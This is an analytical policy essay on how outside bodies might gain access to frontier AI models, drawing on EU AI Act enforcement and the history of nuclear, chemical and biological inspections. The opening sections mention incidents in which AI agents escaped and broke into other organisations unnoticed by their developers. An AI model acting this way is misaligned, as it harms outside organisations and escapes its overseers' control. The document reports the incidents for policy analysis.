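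OpenAI and Anthropic had by then given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, citing a mid-October Euronews report. On 6 November it sent them further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

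Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents had been doing. A legal right to information doesn't help much with events the company itself has not noticed, so an outside body has reason to want logs as well as answers.

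The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet used its power to test a model, more than four months after acquiring it.

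### American pressure on the Act and on other digital laws

American officials objected to the Act's model rules well before the Commission could enforce them. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft code of practice, which tells developers how they can meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported the letter, and the Commission confirmed receiving it. Two months earlier, at the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance had complained more generally about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

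Many of the more serious threats concerned other laws. The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms treat their competitors. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Neither law was written to let the Commission test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so these threats are weak evidence of how Washington would react if the AI Office asked for a model's weights.

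The laws are easy to confuse because they often involve the same companies. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Help Net Security notes that the Commission's investigation of X over sexualised images made with the AI tool Grok falls under the Digital Services Act.

The American campaign reached the AI Act in late 2025. In November the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering delaying parts of the Act, and quoted an official who said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments. Later that month Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower American tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. By then the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026.

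The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. Any American effort to stop those powers from taking effect failed. It is hard to say how much of the delay to the high-risk rules the American government caused, because more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards for those systems were late.

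The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke a stronger reaction. Bloomberg noted that they might increase tensions with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The June order that cut Europeans off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was separate, because it applied to all foreigners and cited national security. Virkkunen responded by calling Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

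### Signing the code or staying out of Europe

Most leading American developers signed the code of practice, contrary to their government's position. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

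The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and covers much of what an outside examiner would want to know, including how developers assess risks and guard against insiders. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes the chapter's security rules, which range from multi-factor authentication to the physical protection of hardware. Meta refused to sign the code, but it kept all its duties under the Act and would have to show compliance in some other way. The Commission had warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information.

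Developers have sometimes kept products out of Europe, though mostly because of other laws. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation after a dispute about using people's data for training. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 also excluded Europeans. The dispute in both cases was mainly about privacy. In 2026, Europeans lost access to the most advanced American models because of decisions in Washington. These cases offer little evidence that the threat of an examination by the AI Office has driven frontier models out of Europe, although the office has not yet demanded an examination.

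Chinese developers have engaged less with the EU's rules. None was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code in August 2025. Tencent released its open-weight model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 under a licence that did not apply in the EU. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked its chatbot. But a year later DeepSeek settled a separate case with Italy's competition authority by promising to warn users more clearly about false answers. Both cases concerned the chatbot rather than the model, and neither was brought under the AI Act.

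The August requests went further because they put questions to Chinese companies under the model rules. The Commission has not published the answers or said which companies sent them. It can put more pressure on Chinese developers that risk losing paying European customers. A company that publishes its weights for free and earns nearly all its money in China can more easily ignore a fine, and the Commission cannot recall copies that Europeans have already downloaded. The Act still covers a model with systemic risk if its weights are free, but the threat of penalties is weaker.

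The Commission has the least need for a legal right of access when Chinese models are open-weight, because the AI Office can download and test them. But the Chinese government could tell the developers not to give the Commission anything they have not published.

### What Europe's market power has obtained

Europe's market power has so far produced answers that the Commission previously had trouble getting. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, even a summary of training data that the Act already required. After August, companies replied to formal requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered detailed questions about their failures. The legal power probably explains much of this change, but the failures must have mattered too.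 Both companies' agents had just broken into other organisations, so they had good reason to appear cooperative regardless of the law.

Receiving answers still falls some way short of examining models, and the AI Office may not be ready to do much more. Before its powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test the most advanced models. In the open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged EU leaders to make sure the Act is fully enforced, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers'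 claims about computing power and test results.

The Act also gives Europe no right to use a model. A hospital or power company that wants an advanced model to find flaws in its software must still buy or negotiate access. Bertuzzi (2026) observed in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the EU's July plan relied on negotiated access to American models. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency an earlier version of Mythos in the spring, but as of September the agency did not have Mythos 5.1. If the Commission presses American developers hard under the Act, they or their government may be less generous in such negotiations. That could be a serious setback, since European defenders may need the models sooner than the AI Office needs to test them.

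The other burdens have been modest so far. Developers have had to prepare documents and answer questions, but the Commission has neither fined anyone under the model rules nor taken a model off the market. A serious conflict would come if the Commission demanded the weights of an American model. The US government could require an export licence, as it did for Fable 5 in June, and refuse to grant one. The developer would then have to break American law, accept a European fine or withdraw the model from Europe. Its executives could go to prison for breaking American law, while the fine is limited to 3% of turnover, so almost any company would obey the US government. The Commission could reduce the risk of conflict by testing the model on the developer's computers, which the rules allow, but even that would need at least the tacit consent of the US government.

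## What the same powers accepted from earlier inspectors, and why

The United States has let foreign inspectors into its nuclear plants and chemical weapons depots for decades. China and Russia have opened sites to the same inspectors, and all three have refused outsiders access at other times. These decisions are the best evidence of what might persuade a great power to let an outsider examine a frontier model, though none concerned software.

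The table shows what happened in seven cases. Two of them involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Several proposals for an AI agency are modeled on the IAEA.

| Case | What outsiders asked for | What the state allowed | What the state withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, and inspection of the rest | Nothing, because the plan failed | The Soviet Union refused the inspections; the United States kept its bombs |
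| IAEA in the United States, from 1980 | Checks on nuclear material in civilian plants | Checks at plants that the IAEA picks from an American list | All sites "with direct national security significance" |
| IAEA in China, from 1989 | Checks on nuclear material in civilian plants | Checks at plants that the IAEA picks from a Chinese list | All sites that China leaves off the list |
| Chemical weapons inspections in the United States, from 1997 | Routine visits, and short-notice visits to any suspected site | Routine visits, and monitoring while it destroyed its stockpile | Any site, if the president sees a threat to national security |
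| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Declarations, visits and investigations | Nothing, because the United States rejected the text | All the access in the draft |
| Nuclear test ban, from 1996 | Monitoring stations, and on-site inspections once the treaty is in force | Stations in both the United States and China | Ratification, and therefore on-site inspections |
| WHO inquiry into COVID-19 in China, from 2020 | Raw data on early patients, market animals and laboratories | One joint study, with short site visits | Much of the raw data, and an audit of laboratories |

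### A plan that let the leader disarm last

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the others. The authority's staff would be free to enter and leave all member countries. According to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

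Baruch expected international ownership to make inspection easier. If only the international authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else running one would be enough to prove a violation.

The order of the steps made the plan hard for the Soviet Union to accept. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, which would bring foreign geologists into Soviet territory. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole control system was working, and would hand over its technical knowledge in stages. Baruch defended this delay by saying that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon.

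Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. He called for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported in a telegram to Washington (Smith, 1946). Gromyko rejected the American plan outright in a closed meeting on 24 July. The authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States clearly held the majority, according to Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021).

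Inspection may not have been the decisive obstacle to agreement. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. When the Soviet delegation later explained the failure to the United Nations, it stressed that the commission's task had included prohibiting atomic weapons as well as controlling atomic energy.

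A country behind in AI would have a similar reason to distrust any plan that required it to open its laboratories before the leader made concessions.

### Nuclear inspectors in countries that keep their bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons, but not the five recognised nuclear powers, to let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried that inspections would burden their nuclear firms but not their American competitors. The United States therefore offered in December 1967 to accept inspections at its civilian plants, and Britain soon made a similar offer.

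The resulting agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, states that Washington wanted to show other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It covers all American nuclear facilities except those that Washington decides have direct national security significance. Washington gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, and the IAEA chooses from the list.

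The United States can remove a plant from the list at any time, and inspections there must then stop. In exceptional circumstances, it doesn't have to give advance notice. It can also turn down individual inspectors. If a design document is particularly sensitive, the inspectors have to read it on American premises and leave it there. The IAEA may not pass on what it learns to other governments, and it needs American consent even to publish a summary about the nuclear material.

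China's agreement with the IAEA is looser still. The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) covers only the peaceful facilities that China itself designates, so Beijing can leave one out without citing national security. Either side can end the agreement on six months' notice. China has so far put forward 30 facilities, including power reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

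Other countries' behaviour probably influenced China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, when China announced in 1985 that it would open some civilian plants, it was the only one of the five nuclear powers that had not submitted any for inspection, and the IAEA had just carried out its first inspection in the Soviet Union. Being the last holdout is awkward for a government that wants influence in an organisation, and China gave up little by joining in.

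The inspections reveal little about the five powers' weapons programmes. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that nuclear material at the selected facilities in all five had remained in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A state could therefore move material out of the inspectors' reach and still receive a clean report. The agreements don't prohibit these states from making bombs and were never meant to detect it. The IAEA also prefers to spend its limited budget elsewhere. More than 200 licensed American facilities have been eligible for inspection over the years, and it has usually chosen only a few.

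### Sensors instead of visitors

The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 (University of Macau, *Multilateral treaties comparing China and the US*, 2021). Neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force unless both ratify it, but both have let its preparatory organisation build a monitoring network on their territory.

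The stations pick up vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive traces that a nuclear explosion would leave. They send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which shares them with the signatory countries. The United States hosts more than 30 of these facilities. China has agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that all are finished except one station near Beijing, which still lacks a site, and that six stations had been certified by August 2025. Progress has been slow over almost thirty years, but China has kept paying for the system and says it is the second-largest contributor.

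A country gives up very little by hosting a monitoring station. The instruments detect explosions and earthquakes, some of them thousands of kilometres away, but reveal nothing about how a weapon works. In return, the host receives readings from around the world, including from near its rivals' test sites. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force, members will also be able to request on-site inspections, which would expose far more. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty, so neither has to admit inspectors.

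Russia went further and ratified the treaty in 2000, but withdrew its ratification in 2023. It said it would keep its monitoring stations running, which suggests that it too considers them harmless.

### A duty to admit inspectors and a president who may refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places heavier obligations on the great powers than the nuclear agreements do, because it bans the weapons for all its members. Members must destroy their stocks under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and open many ordinary chemical plants to routine visits. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the other's territory. The suspected state may not refuse, although three-quarters of the organisation's executive council can block a request they consider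 abusive.

The convention makes this duty bearable through managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors see a few rooms they pick at random instead of every room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

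Congress added protections when it wrote the convention into American law in 1998. The law lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a refusal could be legal in the United States and still break the treaty. This conflict remains theoretical because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

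Other provisions give the United States control over how inspections are carried out. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, inspections need authorisation from the US National Authority, the body that deals with the convention. The Code also lets the president object to an inspector who would pose a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court may review the objection. Inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis.

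The law also lets the government ask a judge for a warrant if a private company refuses to let inspectors in. The government must explain why the inspectors chose the site, and the judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government's affidavit meets the conditions in the U.S. Code, including proof that the convention is in force. The company therefore has no general right to keep inspectors out.

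Washington accepted these inspections mainly because it had already decided to give up the weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, long before the convention existed. Many American chemical firms also supported the convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined it. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023.

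The US government also included managed access in its nuclear commitments. It signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, which gave inspectors access to more kinds of sites but kept the exclusion for national security. The State Department's submission to the president, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), mentions a supplementary arrangement specifying "particular, but not all" of the measures the government meant to use to protect secrets, so the IAEA would not know all of them in advance.

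### Two refusals

The United States was much less willing to accept inspections of biological laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for most of the next two decades. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would require members to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

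The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. He argued that it would not make countries more confident that others were complying, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Both complaints had some basis. A laboratory can grow dangerous microbes in ordinary equipment and clean up before inspectors arrive. Drug companies had valuable secrets, and the government had secrets too. That September, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant and a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. Inspectors might have uncovered such projects, and other countries might have called them violations.

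But European governments were ready to accept the protocol even though they had large drug companies to protect. The protocol's supporters also complained that negotiators had weakened the inspections partly to satisfy the United States, which then rejected them as too weak.

Russia has been no more open about its military laboratories. In 1992 it agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits to biological sites. Visits to civilian sites followed, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites.

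China's response to COVID-19 shows how a government can support an inquiry and still limit what the investigators learn. In May 2020 China joined the consensus behind a resolution asking the World Health Organization (WHO) to look for the source of the virus. The WHO needed China's permission to enter the country. An international team spent four weeks there in early 2021, two of them in quarantine, and worked with a Chinese team of equal size. The international team visited the Huanan market and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some members said afterwards that Chinese officials had given them summaries of the 174 earliest known cases but not the raw data.

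That July the WHO proposed a second phase, including audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. China rejected it. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories. China maintains that it has shared the relevant data.

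China's reasons for withholding the material are unclear. If a laboratory had caused the pandemic, Beijing would have an obvious reason to hide it, but a government might also refuse to share it simply because it expected hostile countries to use any embarrassing detail against it. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about the origin of the virus, but much stronger evidence that an international body cannot investigate properly when the host decides what it sees.

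### Why inspection agreements are rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain such refusals by arguing that inspectors can learn too much. A team that checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and both sides should usually prefer an agreement that saves them money and leaves their relative strength unchanged. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

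In the model, one state could secretly build a new weapon, and another could respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, meaning that monitoring must make cheating not worth the risk. Roughly, the benefits a cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing them, must be at least as large as the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of building it. The cheat can lose the benefits if the weapon programme succeeds and becomes obvious, or if monitoring exposes it first.

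The second requirement, security, is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. No agreement will work if even the least intrusive inspection that deters cheating reveals more than the host can safely allow. Without this danger, the two states could always find an agreement by making inspections thorough enough, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

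The theory explains why some agreements have no inspectors. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their largest warships because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction for years. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Decades later, the United States and the Soviet Union could count missile silos with spy satellites, so they could conclude the SALT I nuclear arms agreement without admitting each other's inspectors.

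The INF Treaty of 1987, which covered shorter-range missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but later decided that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors could have entered sensitive American factories. American officials then devised a more limited scheme that included a sensor at a missile plant. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

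In Iraq the two sides never found such a compromise. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the disputes were over access to Saddam's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had something to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the war in 2003.

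### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict.

Let *x* be the intrusiveness of inspections, from 0 for none to 1 for complete access, and suppose that *x* is also the chance of detecting a violation. A state gains 6 by cheating and loses 10 if inspectors detect it, so its expected gain is 6 − 10*x*. This is positive when *x* is below 0.6, so inspections less intrusive than that will not deter cheating.

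The agreement is worth 10 to the state, but inspections cost it *kx* in exposed secrets. The number *k* is high if inspectors would learn a lot besides what they came to check. The state will accept inspections as long as *kx* is no more than 10:

- If *k* is 12, it accepts an *x* of up to 10/12, or about 0.83. Any level from 0.6 to 0.83 both deters cheating and satisfies the state, so an agreement is possible.
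- If *k* is 20, it accepts an *x* of only up to 10/20, or 0.5. Inspections have to reach 0.6 to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

The two limits meet when *k* is about 16.7. Managed access helps by lowering *k*, as the sensor did for missiles. Outside information can also help. Suppose satellites and defectors provided a detection chance of 0.2 without inspections, and that this could be added to the inspectors' own chance. Inspectors would then need to provide only 0.4, which the state would accept even if *k* were 20.

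The example assumes that governments punish every violation that inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the agreement. If governments punished only half of the violations they detected, the expected penalty for getting caught would fall from 10 to 5. Deterrence would then require an *x* of 1.2, which is more than complete access, so better inspections alone could not make up for governments' unwillingness to respond.

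In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm a host suffers from exposed secrets depends on what the other side might do with them, so a state can reasonably accept an inspector from one country and refuse the same inspection by another. The illustration omits this important part of their theory by treating the harm as fixed.

### Did the authors pick cases that fit?

Coe and Vaynman say they chose cases that differed widely in period, weapons and type of state. But they already knew how each negotiation had ended when they chose the cases, and they had to judge from documents how severe the danger of exposure had seemed at the time. A researcher who expects to find fear of espionage will find it in most military archives. The arms races in their study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which makes the cases important but does not show that fear of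 exposure caused all that spending.

The first round of talks on the INF Treaty failed in 1983, and the second succeeded in 1987, after negotiators had found a less revealing way to inspect. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, so the new inspection method may not be the main reason the talks succeeded. The American retreat from unlimited inspections is stronger evidence that secrecy mattered. Washington was embarrassed to abandon its own demand, and the most natural explanation is that it wanted to protect its secrets.

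Other scholars look at why states want an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) found that states have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals, sometimes all in one treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argued that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) pointed out that researchers should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

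Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, so seeking superiority doesn't explain why agreements are so rare. This reply is less convincing when a government doubts that its rival would ever concede superiority in an agreement. Baruch's plan faced that difficulty from the beginning.

Cases outside the article give its theory mixed support. The biological weapons protocol fits very well, since Mahley's two objections match the theory's two requirements. Yet European governments judged the same inspections acceptable. The danger of exposure is partly a matter of opinion, and an analyst who infers that danger from a government's refusal can make the theory fit almost any case.

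The test-ban stations also fit this pattern, because they reveal few secrets. The chemical weapons inspections fit it reasonably well, though the United States had so little use for the weapons that it would hardly have been tempted to cheat.

The theory explains much less about the IAEA's work in the nuclear powers. Inspectors there have no forbidden weapons to look for, so deterrence cannot be the purpose. Washington accepted them to persuade other countries to join a treaty, and China accepted them to avoid being the exception. China's refusal to the WHO was not about military secrets either, as far as anyone knows. The theory could explain that refusal only by counting blame and political embarrassment as threats to security, which is plausible for Beijing but goes well beyond the original argument.

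The trade-off is therefore a serious obstacle to inspections, but it does not fully explain why great powers accept or refuse them. These powers have also been more open to inspections when they wanted something from other countries, when they could choose the sites, and when they no longer valued what the inspectors were looking for.

### Where AI differs

A nuclear inspector who is a spy may leave with useful notes, but an AI inspector with access to a model's weights could take the model itself. In the illustration, *k* would be very high for any inspection that gives this access. Leaving the weights with the developer, as the UK institute's tests usually do, would lower *k*. The IAEA already follows a similar rule when it reads sensitive design documents on the host's premises.

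Private ownership of the leading AI models is another complication, because companies would lose trade secrets to inspections that mostly benefited the public. In earlier agreements, governments owned many of the most sensitive sites and could weigh the exposed secrets against the treaty's benefits. The warrant procedure for chemical plants shows that a state can require unwilling owners to admit inspectors. The chemical industry also had a commercial reason to support the convention, and AI companies might need one too, such as an agreement among governments to buy only from developers that accept inspections.

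Private ownership might even have made inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect less danger from inspections when the sites belong to civilian firms with no role in national security. American AI laboratories fit that description less and less, since they now give officials early access to new models and help defend critical infrastructure.

AI also changes too quickly for the usual methods. IAEA inspectors can measure a store of uranium, seal it and return months later to check that nothing is missing. In that time, a developer can give an AI model new tools or train it further, so an old test may be a poor guide to what it can do now. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that monitoring must be more intrusive when a state could acquire a new capability quickly. More frequent inspections would detect more changes but would also expose more secrets.

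The biggest difficulty may be that the same model has both civilian and military uses. The agreements with the IAEA work because the United States and China can put a power station on the list of facilities open to inspection and leave a bomb factory off it. Nobody can separate a frontier model's civilian uses from its military ones that way, so a government that could exclude everything with national security significance could exclude any model worth examining. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are smaller and harder to distinguish from civilian technology.

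Managed access would also need new techniques for AI. Chemical inspectors can still do useful work after the host has logged off its computers, but AI inspectors would have almost nothing to examine. A host might instead let inspectors run agreed tests and see only the scores, much as the sensor at the missile plant revealed only the type of missile. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm that they were testing the right model.

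Large data centres are the exception, because they use enormous amounts of electricity and take a long time to build. Satellites can find many of them, as spies once found battleships, and inspectors could count the chips inside without exposing any model weights.

No treaty yet limits what the great powers may do with frontier AI, so inspectors would have no promise to verify. This could make a modest request for access easier to accept. Inspections meant to deter cheating fail below a minimum level, which was 0.6 in the illustration. A body that only wants to understand the models needs no such minimum and can learn something useful from a single supervised test.

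## Proposals for an international body with access

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". It asks governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations.

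Only the request to companies mentions access for evaluators. The passage on the UN does not specify what the institution would verify or who would have to admit its staff. As Hindustan Times (2026) noted, the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate all of this.

The original signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. France did not sign, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned its absence in the headline. Britain, Japan and India did not sign either. These countries do not necessarily oppose the idea, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said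 that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. The Call remained open to other leaders. Guterres welcomed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The United States and China were also missing. Trump rejected the Call's main idea the next day when he attacked a "globalist scheme," though he may not have had the text in mind. China's ambassador came closer to the Call's position when he asked the Security Council for a global framework, but he did not offer evaluators access to Chinese models. It is unclear whether either government has since answered the Call directly.

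France held its own meeting in November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call for Control as part of the groundwork, and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, the French presidency said that Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan joined remotely. Bessent's participation shows some American interest, but not that the US accepts the text. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

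AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, doubts that a new institution should be the priority. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already punish them under existing law. He is right about the delay, but existing law does not give outsiders a clear right to examine an unreleased model, even in Europe.

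### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written a much more detailed design. Its researchers fear that AI far smarter than humans, built with anything like present methods, would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) therefore proposes stopping the development of more capable general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. Inspectors would need access to confirm that everyone had stopped.

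An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, and its members would fund the regular budget.

The rules depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model:

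- Below 10^22 operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Developers could keep running older models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. The limit is deliberately below what some companies had already used. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

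For a run in the middle band, the technical body would have deeper access than any existing body has. The government would first send it all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the computing involved. The body's staff could read this material under supervision, at the training site or through a secure system. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then each have to approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body could order a pause or request copies of the model, including the finished one.

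Countries would also have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose that size by calculating how long a small cluster would need to reach the training limits. They assume that each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 chips would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

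The United States and China could each draw their own conclusions instead of relying on the technical body's. The body would give both governments information about declared training runs, and each could use its own satellites and other intelligence. Both could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This duplication is expensive, but it suits two governments that would probably not trust an international staff to confirm that the other is complying.

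One weakness is the procedure for challenge inspections. The council must approve them, and it can act only by consensus. As the article on the council is written, either power could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single state such a veto.

To protect secrets, the draft would have the technical body log who reads what, and would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices. That ban is less reassuring because the body could request copies of models, though the draft provides for strong security for whatever the body holds. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex.

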